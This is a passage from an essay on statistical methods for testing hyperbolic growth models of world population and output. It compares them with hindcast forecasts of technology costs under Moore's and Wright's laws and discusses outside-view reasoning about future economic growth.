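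In published fits to population, the predicted date also moves later as data are added. Von Foerster's group, with data to 1958, got 2026; Johansen and Sornette, with data to 1998, got 2052; and Bellina and colleagues, with data to 2020, got 2084. The methods differ, but each of these dates falls between 54 and 69 years after the last data point. Roodman's model, which also estimates B, gives 2175.

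Johansen and Sornette sensibly checked their fit by repeating it on eight versions of their population data with some points removed. Removing up to three of the oldest points, or one or two of the newest, made little difference. Removing the three newest, so that the data ended in 1970, changed the result significantly. The ten-year margin leaves out that version, even though it best shows what a forecaster would have concluded at an earlier date.

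### Different mechanisms, the same curve

Even a curve that passed all these checks would not identify its cause. Bellina and colleagues argue that some earlier authors were wrong to attribute the hyperbolas in population and in milestone lists to a single process. In their equations, N is the number of people, M is the number of milestones, and a, b and β are constants:

population: dN/dt = a·N²

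milestones: dM/dt = b·e^(βM)

The first equation uses a hyperbola for the number of people, while the second uses one for how often milestones occur, so the total number of milestones rises far more slowly than the population. Between 100 years and 10 years before the singularity, population and the frequency of milestones both grow tenfold, but at the fitted β of 0.513 the increase in frequency requires only four or five new milestones.

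The two equations predict different responses to a shock. If a plague killed half of all people, the number added each year would fall to a quarter of its previous level, whereas if a society with 20 milestones lost ten of them, the frequency of new ones would fall about 170-fold. The two hyperbolas look identical on a graph only because the historical record contains nothing like that loss of milestones.

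Several mechanisms can also lead to the same equation. Bellina and colleagues get N² from the number of possible pairs of people, since reproduction takes two. Kremer gets it from the number of potential inventors. His version is more plausible, because people in a country of 100 million do not each have ten times as many children as people in a country of 10 million. Population totals alone cannot show which explanation is right. The two differ in other predictions, such as whether technology improves faster in larger populations.

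### Growth rates and penalties

Plotting growth rate against size avoids the need to choose a reference date. On logarithmic axes, hyperbolic growth appears as a rising line with slope B, exponential growth as a flat line, and a sequence of growth modes as a staircase. Hanson drew such a plot for world output and noted that it looks noisier than the usual one.

The noise is a drawback for ancient data. If two population estimates a century apart are each uncertain by 25%, the yearly growth rate between them could be wrong by half a percentage point, which is five to ten times the actual growth rate in the fifteen centuries before 1500. An error in one estimate also affects both axes. If the figure for the year 1000 is too high, the world looks too large and its growth afterward looks too slow, which makes B look smaller than it is.

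The analyst should then compare several curves and penalize the more flexible ones. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which Nagy and colleagues used for computing, the penalty for each extra adjustable number is the logarithm of the number of observations. Hanson's growth modes fit far more closely than his best hyperbola but have eight adjustable numbers instead of three. With 54 independent observations, the closer fit improves the score by about 185 points and the five extra numbers worsen it by about 20, so the growth modes score much better overall.

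However, this calculation treats the errors as independent. If the 54 observations contain only as much information as eight independent ones, a formula with eight adjustable numbers could match them almost perfectly even if it were wrong. No penalty can fix that, so the remaining test is whether the formula predicts data that the analyst withheld.

### The standard set by single technologies

Research on individual technologies provides the best examples of this kind of test. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues compared how well six formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date, then comparing its forecasts with actual costs after that date.

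Wright's law gave the best forecasts of any of the formulas, and a generalized Moore's law was not far behind, according to *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Under Wright's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, while under the generalized Moore's law they fall by a constant percentage each year. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, grew steadily with the forecasting horizon, at about 2.5% a year.

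The near tie is another case of different mechanisms producing the same curve. If cumulative production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by 20% every five years under either law. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast missed, the other's usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

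Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran a larger test of the generalized Moore's law in *How predictable is technological progress?* They started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, solar panels, household appliances and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting year, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in cost and used that average to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

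They also changed how the model treats errors. The 2013 paper assumed that costs scatter around a fixed trend line, so a year of unusually high costs has no lasting effect. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. This model forecast better over short horizons and predicts how fast errors should grow:

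average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes used, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. With m at 5 and shocks of 5%, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2 after twenty. The actual squared errors were about twice what the formula implies, because shocks in neighboring years tended to have the same sign. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well over nearly the whole 20 years.

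Their forecasts based on past rates were slightly too optimistic at long horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. If technologies usually improved faster and faster, such forecasts would be too pessimistic. The forecasts also improved as the window of past data lengthened from 4 years to 16, whereas older data would make them less accurate if rates kept rising.

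This is good evidence that single technologies tend to improve at steady rates over a decade or two. It is weaker evidence about centuries, because many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly figures. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. Technology as a whole could also accelerate if newer technologies improved faster than older ones, even if each improved at a constant rate. Farmer and Lafond also dropped technologies whose costs had risen, such as nuclear power, so their forecasts probably look somewhat better than a forecaster without hindsight could have managed.

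### What an accelerating curve would have to beat

A superexponential model of world output should at least predict better than the rule that growth continues at its recent rate. The table roughly compares the two using Roodman's estimates of GWP. Both start from the previous period's average growth rate. The simple rule keeps that rate constant, while the superexponential model raises it as output grows, using the growth law with a B of 0.55.

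| Period forecast | Actual rise in output | Forecast with constant growth | Forecast with growth law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1870–1913 | 2.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1913–1950 | 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 1950–1973 | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1973–2019 | 4.7-fold | 9.0-fold | Infinite by 2001 |

Neither method forecasts well. The growth law comes slightly closer in the three periods when growth sped up, but it overshoots badly in the two when growth slowed. It also has an unfair advantage because its B comes from a fit to the whole record up to 2019. Using only one earlier period makes both forecasts more erratic than necessary, but Roodman's full model, fitted to all the data before each date, still underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and has overestimated it since 1960.

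A proper comparison of models would score their probabilities as well as their single forecasts. A model that gave a 10% chance to what happened should score higher than one that gave it 0.1%, even if both had the same central forecast. Roodman's model produces such probabilities, unlike most hyperbolic fits.

The greater difficulty is that there is only one world economy, so five periods provide only five results, compared with thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies. New data will help a little. At Roodman's fitted values, ignoring random shocks, output in 2029 should be about 2.4 times its 2019 level, while growth at the average rate of the 2010s would make it about 1.4 times. A result near 1.4 would not rule out a later surge, but it would count against the idea that growth steadily speeds up as the economy gets larger.

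### A rough pattern as a warning

Roodman uses the long-run curve as an outside view, which is what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called judging a case by the record of similar cases instead of by its own details. He does not ask readers to believe that output will become infinite in 2047. Kahneman and Tversky found that forecasts improve when people add an outside view to a detailed one. The usual detailed view of the world economy is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and Roodman's curve shows that growth rates have changed greatly before.

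For this purpose, the curve does not have to be exactly right. Over 50 years, output rises 3.4-fold if growth stays at 2.5% a year and 117-fold if it is 10% a year. If the faster rate has only a 5% chance, the expected rise is still 9-fold, so even a small chance of acceleration matters for planning. The table also shows the risk of assuming constant growth, since output rose far more than the constant-growth forecasts predicted in three of the five periods.

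This is a good argument for wide margins of error, but it supports a slump or a collapse as much as a surge, as Roodman acknowledges. It also leaves open which past cases to use. Twelve thousand years of world output suggest acceleration, the last fifty years suggest a slowdown, and the record of single technologies suggests steady rates. All of these are outside views, so a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one, and a close fit to the longest record is not enough.
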